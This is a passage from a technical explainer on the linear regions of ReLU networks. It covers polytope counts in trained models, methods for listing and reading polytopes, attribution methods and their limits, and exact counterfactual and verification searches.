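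The results for deeper networks concern regions that depend only on the function. Deciding whether a network has more than one activation polytope is trivial, since any first-layer unit with a non-zero weight creates a second. But the construction also has a consequence for shortening a network's description. Checking that two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer, and is coNP-complete if they have two or more. So there is probably no fast general test of whether a shortened network still computes exactly the same function.

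All these results are about the worst case, and they do not prevent anyone from listing the polytopes of a particular small network.

### Counts in trained networks

Chu and colleagues in 2018 and Sudjianto and colleagues in 2020 counted the polytopes that contained training data in networks they had trained themselves.

| Data | Inputs | Units per hidden layer | Training examples | Polytopes with training data | Source |
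|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 2 | 4, 16, 2 | 20,000 | 266 | Chu and colleagues |
| Images of ankle boots and bags | 784 | 8, 2 | 8,000 | 78 | Chu and colleagues |
| Images of coats and pullovers | 784 | 8, 2 | 8,000 | 23 | Chu and colleagues |
| Noisy wave | 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 1,600 | 64 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
| Two noisy circles | 2 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 1,600 | 530 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
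| Boston house prices | 13 | 20, 20 | about 400 | 155 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
| FICO credit data | 35 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | Sudjianto and colleagues |

The ten hidden units of the boots-and-bags network have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and OpenBox found 78. Chu and colleagues say such gaps arise because later units depend on earlier ones, but that cannot fully explain this one. The eight units in the first layer define eight hyperplanes in a 784-dimensional space, which produce all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of sides unless their weight vectors are linearly dependent. The network should therefore have at least 256 polytopes, although some may lie outside the range of real pixel values. OpenBox counted only the polytopes that contain training images, so the count depends as much on where the images lie as on the network.

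On the credit data there is almost one polytope per training example. Sudjianto and colleagues report that 98.2% of the polytopes held either a single example or examples of a single class. The share was 84.9% for the circles data. In the house-price data, which has no classes, 52.9% of the polytopes held a single example. The researchers treat such polytopes as a sign that the network has too many parameters.

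The 98.2% figure includes two kinds of polytope. Those whose examples all belong to one class may lie far from the decision boundary, as many would in any accurate classifier. Those with a single example are more worrying, and the published totals imply that they are common. If s polytopes hold one example each, the other 7,423 − s hold at least two, so with 7,897 training examples s must be at least 2 × 7,423 − 7,897 = 6,949. At least 93.6% of the polytopes on the credit data therefore hold exactly one applicant.

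This weakens the claim that people can read the model. They can still explain any one score, because each applicant has an exact linear formula with 35 weights. But the list of formulas is nearly as long as the list of applicants, and it probably would not cover the next applicant. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule of thumb, takes the chance that the next observation is of a new kind to be the share of past observations whose kind has occurred only once. Here that share is at least 6,949 out of 7,897, or 88%. The estimate is rough, because the network was trained only on the old applicants, but it suggests that nearly nine in ten new applicants would fall into polytopes not on the list.

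The credit problem didn't need so many pieces either. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged them, a single logistic regression predicted about as well as the network. In a case study on home loans with 55 inputs, they used a network with only two layers of five units. It had 62 polytopes. Fourteen of these held a single example or a single class, and the largest held 2,303 loans, about a third of the data. The network's accuracy was comparable to that of the best models they had reported earlier. A person can look through 62 linear models, though not easily. Choosing a large network when a small one is enough can therefore make an exact description useless without improving accuracy.

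### Ways to list or draw the polytopes

Listing only the polytopes that contain data, as OpenBox and the unwrapper do, requires the least computation. It is feasible even for quite large networks, because the list can never be longer than the dataset.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* uses the neighbour-to-neighbour search described earlier to find every polytope in a chosen area. In a network with M hidden units, finding the neighbours of one polytope takes up to M linear programs. One example network, with two inputs and a single layer of 20 units, has 91 polytopes in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so searching the square takes up to 20 × 91 = 1,820 linear programs. In a deeper network, the algorithm finds the polytopes of the first layer and then divides each of them. In another example, with layers of 10 and 5 units, 20 first-layer polytopes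 become 41.

Other exhaustive methods push the whole area through the network layer by layer and produce no finished polytopes until the last layer. Traversal can start from an input of interest and stop at any time. If it finishes, a user can prove a property for the whole area by checking it in every polytope.

The amount of computation depends on how many of the units' boundaries pass through the area, so the area has to be small or have few dimensions. A polytope in a large network with 784 inputs can have well over a thousand neighbours, and there may be a million polytopes within two steps of it. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, any polytope can be reached from any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^L sides, where m is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of hidden layers. This limit does not depend on the number of inputs. It is 9² = 81 sides for hidden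 layers of 8 and 2 units, but about 2.8 million for four layers of 40, so the result is informative mainly for shallow networks.

SplineCam draws the polytopes on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Restricted to that slice, the network is itself a piecewise-linear network with two inputs, so the typical number of pieces grows with N² instead of N^d, and a computer can find them all. The picture is exact, but it covers only a tiny part of the space. If the slice passes through three photographs, nearly every other point on it is a blend of the three, which no camera would produce. A large polytope may also appear as a sliver, or not at all. Slices are therefore useful for seeing how boundaries bend and bunch together, but not for counting polytopes or explaining predictions.

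A complete list can also be converted into other notations. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, use the term "regional format" for a set of pairs, each consisting of a linear function and the polyhedron on which it applies. Their algorithm produces one for ReLU networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose output layer clips values to that range. From this format one can write the network as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and then as formulas in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows every degree of truth between 0 and 1. Both forms are useful for verification. The conversion takes polynomial time in the length of the list, but Preto and Finger warn that the list itself may be exponentially longer than the network. The list may also need to grow further, because the conversion requires, for every pair of regions, some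 linear function that is nowhere above the first region's function on the first region and nowhere below the second's on the second. Where no such function exists, one has to split regions until it does.

### Reading groups of polytopes

None of these methods makes the full list of polytopes in a large image classifier readable. Black and colleagues proposed looking at groups of polytopes instead. Two neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one unit, so the network applies similar linear functions in both unless that unit has unusually large weights. A group of many neighbouring polytopes might therefore have a single meaning, even if no individual polytope is worth examining.

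Black and colleagues wanted an alternative to interpreting single units or directions, which are fixed combinations of the units in a layer. Single units often respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions work better, but their meaning can change when the activations are scaled. When Black and colleagues multiplied the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar by increasingly large factors, the network began to classify it as a cheetah. In a purely linear network, the prediction would have stayed the same.

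They studied the polytopes into which later layers divide a hidden layer's activations. They recorded which units in those later layers were on or off, and measured the distance between two such patterns by counting the units that differed. They then tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* predicted that small regions of activation space would have a single meaning even where a direction has several. It used a standard clustering algorithm to group nearby activations. Most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA strings and particular emotions in GPT-2. Grouping by on/off pattern alone also produced groups with recognisable themes. One group in an early layer of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained phrases for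 groups of patients in medical trials.

This is weak support for polytopes in particular because, as the paper acknowledges, any method that groups sufficiently close activations should give similar results. The paper also used matrix factorisation to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, and these were also largely single-themed. Well-chosen directions therefore seem to give much of the same interpretability without polytopes.

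The prediction about boundaries was better supported. If polytopes reflect meaning, there should be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Because images of different classes are also farther apart, Black and colleagues divided the number of differing units by the distance between the two activations. Boundaries were denser between classes in the trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained network. The difference was small but highly statistically significant, and it grew in later layers.

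Their last prediction was that scaling an activation up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, but scaling activations up often changed the class in areas with few boundaries. Dense boundaries therefore seem to mark how far one can shrink an activation before its meaning changes, but not how far one can enlarge it.

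Black and colleagues say they are not sure that the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and they had not found a way to use polytopes to break a network into features that can be understood separately. Rewriting the network in terms of groups of similar polytopes is also no longer exact, because a group has no single local linear classifier and any description of it is again an approximation. In GPT-2, even the individual polytopes are approximate because its GELU units are smooth.

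### Transformers and single inputs

GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network used in nearly all large language models. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called an embedding. Three of its components prevent it from being piecewise linear.

- Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so the divisor changes with the input.
- Smooth activation functions such as Swish, which computes z · sigmoid(z), have no straight segments. Many recent models also multiply a Swish output by another linear function of the same input, which makes a product of two varying quantities.
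- Attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of products between pairs of tokens, so they too depend on the input.

Replacing Swish with ReLU would fix only part of this problem. Even without the softmax, attention multiplies functions of the input together, and the product of two linear functions is generally not linear on any region.

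*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a transformer's computation can be written as a linear map for one input at a time. Despite the title, Golden does not claim that transformers are piecewise linear. He runs the model on a text and holds certain factors at the values they take there: the divisor in each normalisation layer, the Swish output or its sigmoid factor, and the attention weights. The remaining computation is linear in the embeddings, and differentiating it gives one matrix per token. He calls these matrices together the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

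Golden tested this on six families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The relative error in reproducing the output was about one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and about one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian, which differentiates every factor, did not reproduce the output.

A single Swish unit shows the limits of this kind of exactness. At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the sigmoid at 0.88 gives the linear function 0.88z, which matches the output at z = 2. But at z = 2.1 it predicts 1.85, and the true output is 1.87. The derivative at z = 2 is 1.09, and adding 0.1 × 1.09 to 1.76 gives the correct 1.87. The derivative therefore predicts the effect of a small change, which the fixed sigmoid gets wrong, but multiplying the derivative by z does not reproduce the output. In a ReLU network,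 the same weights predict the effect of any change within the polytope and, with the intercept added, reproduce the output.

The linear map is also not unique. Suppose a unit computes Swish(a) · b, where a and b are both linear in the input. Golden holds Swish(a) fixed and lets b vary, but one could instead hold b and the sigmoid of a fixed and let a vary. Both choices reproduce the output exactly but assign different weights to the input, so matching the output at a single point cannot show which weights are the right explanation.

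The matrices are too large to read in any case. In Llama 3.2 3B an embedding has 3,072 entries, so each token's matrix has about 9.4 million. Golden uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by strength, and finds that a few components account for most of each matrix. He looks up the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to the strongest components. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", these tokens include "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "Golden" in the later layers of several models, alongside many with no obvious connection to the text, while the results from the early layers are unintelligible.

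He also used a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" to steer three models on other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices contain something the models use, but he gives only one example for each model.

The method treats a transformer as an input-dependent linear model, which computes weights from the input and then multiplies the input by them. Two texts need not share a matrix, so there is no list of pieces to compile. Golden notes that the matrices would be very different even for a nearby input, but argues that this matters less for language, since a model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens. But people who want to understand a prediction often ask how it would change if one word were different. Changing the word changes all the matrices, so the ones for the original text do not answer that question.

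## What the weights inside one polytope say and leave out

At (0.8, 0.6), the small network's local linear classifier computes −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5, which can be read like any other linear classifier. Each weight gives the effect of a small change in its feature, so raising x₂ by 0.05 raises the score by 0.25, and raising x₁ by 0.05 lowers it by 0.05. Multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives contributions of −0.8 from x₁ and 3 from x₂. Adding these to the intercept of −1.5 gives the score, 0.7.

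The weights inside a polytope are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which any deep-learning library computes in one backward pass. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that two older attribution methods already return these quantities. Saliency gives exactly the local weights, and Input×Gradient gives exactly the product of each weight and its input value. Rewriting a network to explain one prediction therefore produces the same weights as computing the gradient directly.

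Rewriting gives the set of inputs on which the weights hold, whereas a gradient routine returns only the weights, (−1, 5). The polytope is defined by x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂, so if x₁ stays at 0.8, the weight of 5 on x₂ is correct for every x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8. If x₂ stays at 0.6, the weight of −1 on x₁ is correct for every x₁ above 0.6. Within those limits, we can calculate exactly how changing one feature would affect the output.

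With more than two classes, the weights of a single class can mislead even inside the polytope. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function to every logit changes each class's gradient but none of the softmax probabilities. Suppose we add 10x₁ to every logit of a three-class network. Each class's weight on x₁ rises by 10, so x₁ looks like strong evidence for every class, but the predictions don't change. Subtracting one class's weights from another's removes the problem because the added function cancels. Chu and colleagues define a class's "decision features" as its own row of weights, so the objection applies to those features. It doesn't apply to the small network's single score, which already compares two classes.

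### Weights that change sign

When an input crosses the line x₁ = x₂, the weight of x₁ changes from −1 to 2. The points (0.61, 0.60) and (0.59, 0.60) lie on opposite sides of the line but have almost the same score, 0.89 and 0.88. If they were loan applicants, the bank would have to tell one that x₁ counted against them and the other that it counted in their favour.

Both explanations are correct for small changes, but a single weight can be wrong for larger ones. With x₂ at 0.6, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as x₁ goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and then it falls. At x₁ = 0.45 the weight is 2, so raising x₁ to 0.8 should add 0.7 to the score. It adds only 0.1, because most of the increase in x₁ is past the line, where the score falls.

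Trained networks have such reversals too. Sudjianto and colleagues merged the polytopes of their two-circles network into a few larger regions and fitted a new logistic regression in each. The coefficient of x₂ was 4.1 in one of the two largest regions and −3.5 in the other, both clearly different from zero. Opposite signs are expected when one class surrounds the other, because moving up brings a point below the inner circle closer to it but takes a point above it further away. The opposite signs correctly describe a round boundary, and any single sign for x₂ would be wrong.

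Chu and colleagues measured how often similar inputs receive different weights. They took 600 test images from each of their two clothing datasets and compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. The weights pointed in exactly the same direction for only about half of the images. Their method guarantees consistent weights only within a polytope, and two similar images may well lie in different polytopes. SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby inputs, so near a face between two polytopes it blends the weights from both sides.

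Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel within a single weight. At (0.8, 0.6), the unit h₁ contributes 2 to the weight of x₁ and h₂ contributes −3, which leaves −1. In an example from Lim and colleagues, one unit adds −x₁ + x₂ to the score and another adds −x₁ − x₂ + 4. Where both units are on, x₂ has a weight of zero, although both use it.

They regard such sums as mixed messages and propose explaining a prediction by a path, which is a connected subset of the active units chosen because it favours the predicted class. In their example, at the input (1, 4), they keep only the first unit. This path gives a score of 4, whereas the network's actual score is 3. The explanation is clearer because it omits part of the computation.

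For an image classifier with ten classes, the selected paths nevertheless ranked pixels better than the complete weights. When Lim and colleagues restored pixels in order of importance, performance averaged 0.936 over the whole process for the selected paths and 0.883 for weight times value. When they deleted pixels in that order, it averaged 0.179 for the selected paths and 0.215 for weight times value, where lower is better. This is probably because restoring or deleting many pixels moves the image far outside its polytope, where the exact weights no longer apply.

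### The intercept and the choice of zero

The intercept is part of the score but belongs to no feature. Dividing it among the features requires a baseline for each one, and the choice of baseline can change the sign of a feature's contribution. Suppose we record x₁ as its distance above 1, so that 0.8 becomes −0.2, and adjust the network's biases so that every output stays the same. The weight of x₁ is still −1, but its contribution is now +0.2 instead of −0.8, and the intercept falls to −2.5.

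*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests this on images of handwritten digits, with one network that takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and another that takes them from −1 to 0. The two networks have identical gradients, but multiplying the gradient by the input gives different maps. An input's contribution is therefore meaningful only if zero is a meaningful starting point for that input. Zero late payments is a natural starting point, but a black pixel is harder to justify as one.

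One can also explain only the difference between the current input's score and that of a chosen baseline input. Integrated gradients, a well-known example, multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. The table divides the same score of 0.7 in each of these ways.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
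| Weight times value | −0.8 | 3.0 | −1.5 (intercept) | 0.7 |
| The same, with x₁ measured from 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.5 (intercept) | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −1.94 | 2.14 | 0.5 (score at baseline) | 0.7 |

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that no method that gives each feature one score can satisfy two reasonable requirements in general. The first, weak dependence, is that within one linear piece, the scores may depend on the local weights and intercept but not on where in the piece the input lies. The second, completeness, is that the network's output can be computed from the scores and the input.

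The proof relies on an attribution having fewer numbers than the classifier it explains. With D features, a local linear classifier has D weights and an intercept, or D + 1 numbers, while an attribution has only D. Under weak dependence, the attribution depends only on those D + 1 numbers, so at least two different classifiers must have the same attribution. Completeness would then require both classifiers to give the same output at every input in the polytope, which two different linear functions cannot do.

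This argument holds only if the scores vary continuously with the weights. Otherwise, one could encode the intercept in a score by interleaving the intercept's digits with those of a weight, though nobody could read the result.

Comparing the input with a baseline does not generally eliminate the intercepts, because the linear piece containing the baseline has its own. They cancel if the input and baseline lie on the same piece, and they are all zero if the network has no biases.

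The gradient satisfies weak dependence but not completeness, because the attribution is (−1, 5) whether the intercept is −1.5 or 100. Integrated gradients accounts for the difference from the baseline but violates weak dependence. It gives x₂ the larger score at (0.8, 0.6), as the table shows, but at (0.8, 0.4), in the same polytope, it gives −2.13 to x₁ and 1.33 to x₂, so x₁ looks more important. Yet the network is five times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁ at both points. The reversal comes from the neighbouring polytope, which has weights of −3 and 3 and contains five-sixths of the line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.4).

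Other work suggests that weight times value is hard to replace. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine three requirements from earlier research: completeness with respect to a baseline, a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output, and attributions for a sum of models that equal the sum of each model's attributions. For a model that is linear everywhere, the only attribution that meets all three is each weight times the feature's difference from the baseline. For a smooth curved model, the attribution also includes a remainder, whose size they bound by the model's curvature. The bound is of little use for a ReLU network whose slope changes abruptly at a face, because any smooth approximation of that face must be very sharply curved. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the first two requirements too restrictive and keep only the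 third in their own framework.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that an explanation needs more numbers. Their full-gradient decomposition writes the output f of a ReLU network as

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b,

where b lists all the biases in the network and ∇_b f is the gradient with respect to them. At (0.8, 0.6) the first term is 2.2. The bias of h₁ contributes 2 × (−1) = −2, h₂ has no bias, and the output bias contributes 0.5. The bias terms sum to −1.5, so the decomposition is the local linear classifier with its intercept itemised. It meets both demands because it has a separate number for each bias, though a large network has far too many biases for anyone to read the list.

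The itemised list also doesn't explain why a unit is off. At (0.2, 0.4), it attributes the whole score to the output bias. The features matter there because they satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂, which keeps both units off. Only the polytope's inequalities contain that information.

In image classifiers, the intercept can be too informative to ignore. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that a network using only the bias part of its scores still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, while guessing among the 100 classes would get about 1%. Intercepts that were the same for every image would do no better than guessing, so they must vary with image content.

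For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the terms into a single heat map, called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each layer's map and add the maps, leaving out the biases of the fully connected layers. The result is easier to look at than thousands of separate terms, but it again gives each pixel one score, so the impossibility result applies to it.

### Correlated features

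Suppose x₁ and x₂ are credit scores from two agencies and nearly always agree. If both equal t, with t above 0.5, the classifiers on the two sides of the line give the same score, 4t − 1.5. The training data strongly support the total weight of 4 but provide almost no evidence about whether to split it into −1 and 5 or into 2 and 2, so the −1 on x₁ may be an accident of training.

The exact weight still describes the network correctly, since raising x₁ alone would lower the score. But real applicants hardly ever differ in x₁ alone, and a reader would be wrong to conclude that a good score from the first agency is bad for credit. Any linear model has this problem, as Lipton showed with his vaccination example. A piecewise-linear network makes it worse, because each polytope can divide the total differently.

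Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features make many coefficients hard to interpret, and recommend refitting merged regions with a penalty on large weights. The refitted coefficients are more stable, but they belong to a new model and no longer describe the original network exactly. Sudjianto and colleagues also say that their local interpretations apply only to polytopes with enough training examples. This is a severe restriction for the credit network, where at least 93.6% of the listed polytopes contain one applicant each.

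### Hundreds of pixels

An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives each class 784 weights, which people can only make sense of as a picture. Chu and colleagues drew these pictures for the polytope that contained the most images. In the network that separates ankle boots from bags, the weights highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. The researchers found these weights as easy to understand as those of an ordinary logistic regression, which classified 99.7% of test images correctly, compared with 99.9% for the network.

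Coats and pullovers are harder to tell apart. The network reached 86.8% on them and logistic regression 83.9%, but the network's weights were cluttered, and Chu and colleagues concede that they may be hard to understand. In these two cases, the weights were easy to read only where a simpler model would have done nearly as well. The researchers judged clarity themselves, and they later made the pictures clearer by constraining the weights during training.

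Part of the difficulty is that a pixel is a poor unit of explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that one can still recognise a bicycle in a photograph if any single pixel is missing, but less easily if all the pixels of a wheel are missing. A weight measures how the output changes when one pixel gets brighter. Inside the polytope one can add the effects of changing many pixels, but removing a whole wheel will usually take the image out of the polytope.

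### Tracing one prediction with Re3

*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes ReLU Region Reasoning, or Re3. Re3 computes the local weights and intercept in the same way as OpenBox, but it works on one input at a time and records every layer, so the intermediate steps are visible as well.

Barua and colleagues show the record as a Sankey diagram, in which bands run from the features through the hidden units to the predicted class. A band's width is the absolute value of a connection's weight times its input. They trace an iris flower through a network with layers of eight and four units. Petal width mainly feeds three units of the first layer, and these feed one unit of the second layer, which largely determines the score for the species virginica.

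Because the diagram uses absolute values, it shows where large signals go but not whether they raise or lower the score. In the small network at (0.8, 0.6), x₁ would send bands of equal width, 0.8, to h₁ and h₂, although the first raises the score by 1.6 and the second lowers it by 2.4.

Re3 also converts the contributions to a logit into contributions to a probability, using the derivatives of the softmax function. Only the logit contributions are exact, although Barua and colleagues describe the probability contributions as exact too. If the small network's score of 0.7 goes through the logistic function, the probability is 0.668 and the derivative is 0.222. Multiplying the score by the derivative gives 0.155, which equals neither the probability nor its distance from one half (0.168), because the logistic function is curved.

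To show users how far they can trust the weights, Barua and colleagues estimate the distance to the nearest face by dividing each unit's input by the length of its weight vector and taking the smallest result. At (0.8, 0.6) this gives 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, so the weights hold for any change to the input smaller than that. Only 26.7% of the test flowers were more than half a standard deviation from a face in an iris network with one hidden layer, and 6.7% were in a network with three. But the printed formula uses each unit's own weights, so for later layers it measures distance in the previous layer's outputs. Distance in the input space requires the multiplied-out weights.

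On handwritten digits, the fully connected networks produced between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, putting nearly every image in its own region. Barua and colleagues reduced the number by using a convolutional network to turn each image into 128 features and applying Re3 only to the layers after it. The weights are then exact for those 128 features, but the features themselves still need to be explained.

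### Plotting many polytopes at once

Sudjianto and colleagues offer three ways to look at the weights of many polytopes together. A local linear profile plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and a short line for each polytope. The slope of each line is the feature's weight in that polytope, and the line is shifted so that its average over the polytope's training examples is zero.

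For x₁ in the small network, the slopes would be −1, 2, −3 and 0, so the plot makes sign changes easy to see. With several features, the lines overlap, because polytopes that are far apart may cover the same values of x₁. The plot does not show which values of the other features go with each line, and the shift removes the level of the score. The published plots show only the 10 or 30 polytopes with the most training examples.

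Joint importance reduces each feature to one number by squaring its weight in every polytope, multiplying each square by the number of training examples in that polytope and adding the results. It then scales the sums for all the features and the intercept to total 1. If the small network had equally many examples in its four polytopes, the counts would cancel, leaving 1 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 14 for x₁, 38 for x₂ and 5 for the intercept, or shares of about 25%, 67% and 9%.

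These shares give a quick ranking, but squaring removes the signs, so a feature that always raises the score can have the same importance as one that raises it for half the inputs and lowers it for the rest. Squaring also exaggerates differences of scale. For example, recording years of work in months divides the weight by 12 and the unscaled importance by 144.

A parallel coordinate plot keeps the signs of the weights. Each feature has a vertical axis, and each polytope is a line that crosses every axis at that feature's weight. If all the lines cross an axis above zero, Sudjianto and colleagues infer that the feature always raises the prediction. Crossings on both sides of zero may mean that the feature's own effect is curved or that its effect depends on another feature, and the plot doesn't show which.

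Inferring "always raises" from "all positive" is valid only for the polytopes in the plot, and the researchers leave out every polytope that contains only one example or one class. On the credit data, this removes 98.2% of the 7,423 polytopes, leaving about 134. New inputs can also fall in polytopes that contained no training examples. In the largest network that Barua and colleagues trained to detect spam, 235 of the 507 regions that contained test emails had contained no training emails.

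## What the boundaries add: smallest changes and proofs

The weights inside a polytope give the effect of a small change, but people affected by a decision often want to know how large a change would reverse it. Someone refused a loan may ask what would have got it approved. A counterfactual explanation is the input closest to the original that the classifier puts in another class. We need the polytope's inequalities as well as its weights to find this input and prove that no closer one exists.

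### The nearest change in the small network

At (0.8, 0.6) the small network's score is 0.7, and the local classifier is −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5. The score falls fastest in the direction (1, −5), opposite to the weight vector. A step of length one in that direction lowers the score by the length of the weight vector, √26 ≈ 5.1. Reaching zero therefore takes a step of 0.7/√26 ≈ 0.137, which ends at about (0.827, 0.465), with nearly all of the change in x₂.

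This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same for the whole step. They do, because the nearest face of the polytope, x₁ = x₂, is 0.141 away. The disc of radius 0.137 around the input therefore lies inside the polytope, so no other polytope can contain a closer change of class. This also proves that every input inside the disc is positive; knowing the weights alone would not be enough to prove it.

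Finding the smallest change that flips the class often requires searching more than one polytope. The point (0.2, 0.4) lies in the polytope where both units are off, and that whole polytope is positive. The nearest change of class is at about (0.383, 0.217), 0.259 away, in the polytope where only h₂ is on.

The nearest point on the decision boundary can lie in a neighbouring polytope even when the input's own polytope contains both classes. The point (0.8, 0.15) is negative, with only h₂ on. Inside its polytope, the nearest boundary point is (0.558, 0.392), at a distance of 0.342. The neighbouring polytope, where both units are on, contains a boundary point at (0.740, 0.448), which is 0.304 away. Searching only the first polytope would overstate the necessary change by about 12%.

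*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* gives a general search for the nearest input that belongs to another class. In each polytope, a convex program (a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably) finds the closest such input that satisfies the inequalities. Once the search has found one at distance r, it can skip every polytope that lies entirely farther away, and r shrinks whenever the search finds a closer input. When no unvisited polytope is left within r, the closest input found is the nearest overall. The search is quick for inputs close to the decision boundary and slow for the rest.

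The same traversal can prove that no change to the input within given limits alters the predicted class. The researchers tried this on 50 handwritten digits and a network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search found a change that altered the prediction for 11 digits. For the other 39, it checked every polytope within the limits and proved that no such change exists. With a limit of 0.05, it often found a change in the digit's own polytope, but for some digits it visited more than 10,000 polytopes before finding one.

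### PICE

Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, start from the complete list of polytopes instead. Their algorithm builds activation patterns one unit at a time and uses linear programs to drop patterns that no input can produce. For example, if no input puts the first three units in the states off, on, on, the algorithm skips every longer pattern that begins that way. It then cuts the polytopes along the decision boundary, so each piece has a single class, and looks for the nearest point in any piece of the desired class. They prove that if any input has another class, PICE finds the closest one in Euclidean distance.

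They tested it on four income and credit datasets, using networks with three layers of seven units. The table compares average distances on two of these datasets, Adult and Lending Club, for PICE, two faster variants, a general-purpose counterfactual search by Wachter and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner's adversarial attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a classifier. The attack succeeded for 88% of the Adult inputs and 82% of the Lending Club inputs, while the other methods succeeded for all of them.

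| Method | Distance, Adult | Distance, Lending Club | Seconds per input, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.064 | 0.015 | 63.5 |
| PICE, only polytopes that contain data | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| PICE, only polytopes sampled near the input | 0.507 | 4.528 | 0.7 |
| Wachter search | 0.687 | 0.087 | 0.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.335 | 0.021 | 0.2 |

On the Adult data, PICE's changes were less than a tenth as large as those of the Wachter search, but PICE took about a minute per input even on a network with 21 hidden units. Searching only the polytopes that contain data gave the same average distances in under a hundredth of the time, though without the guarantee. Sampling was much less reliable, and on the Lending Club data it returned changes about 300 times larger than necessary.

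The nearest input is not always useful advice. On the Lending Club data, PICE changed 64 features on average, each by a tiny amount. A sparse variant changed three, but the average distance rose from 0.015 to 2.13, and it found no answer for 13% of the applicants. Many of the features also represent categories as zeros and ones. The guarantee applies to continuous values, so the nearest input may describe an applicant who is 2% of the way from renting a home to owning one. Villani and colleagues also report results after rounding to whole categories, but the rounded input need not be the nearest valid one. The nearest input also depends on how the features are scaled.

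An input exactly on the decision boundary is also fragile. When the researchers varied the PICE inputs slightly, only about half of the variations kept the new class. Moving each input a little farther along the same line raised the share to almost 99%. A bank that gives such advice should therefore include a margin. The bank can also add any convex limits before the search, such as a ceiling on the salary it may ask for, and the result is the nearest input within those limits.

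### Proofs about whole regions

A complete list of polytopes also makes it possible to prove or disprove claims about all inputs. In the small network, the weight of x₂ is 5, 2, 3 or 0, depending on the polytope. None of these is negative, so raising x₂ never lowers the score.

Dethise and Canini (2024), in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, list every linear region of a network within an area that the user chooses. They describe the network to a mixed-integer linear solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The solver finds a pattern of on and off units that occurs in the area, they exclude that pattern, and the process repeats until no patterns are left. Each pattern gives a polytope and its linear function.

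Their largest example is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video from 25 inputs. They fixed 23 inputs at their averages and varied the other two, the connection speed and the amount of video already stored. The resulting map is exact and shows that the network switches straight from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never chooses 1,200, although that setting is available. But the proof holds only when the 23 inputs have those fixed values. All their examples took between seconds and a few minutes, and they say that the method does not suit image or language models.

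If the question is about one prediction, a single polytope may be enough. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), answers "why this class?" with the inequalities of the input's polytope, plus those that make the predicted class score highest, after removing redundant ones. For (0.8, 0.6) these are

x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and −x₁ + 5x₂ > 1.5.

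Every input that satisfies all three is positive. This is a sufficient condition, and it covers only part of the positive class.

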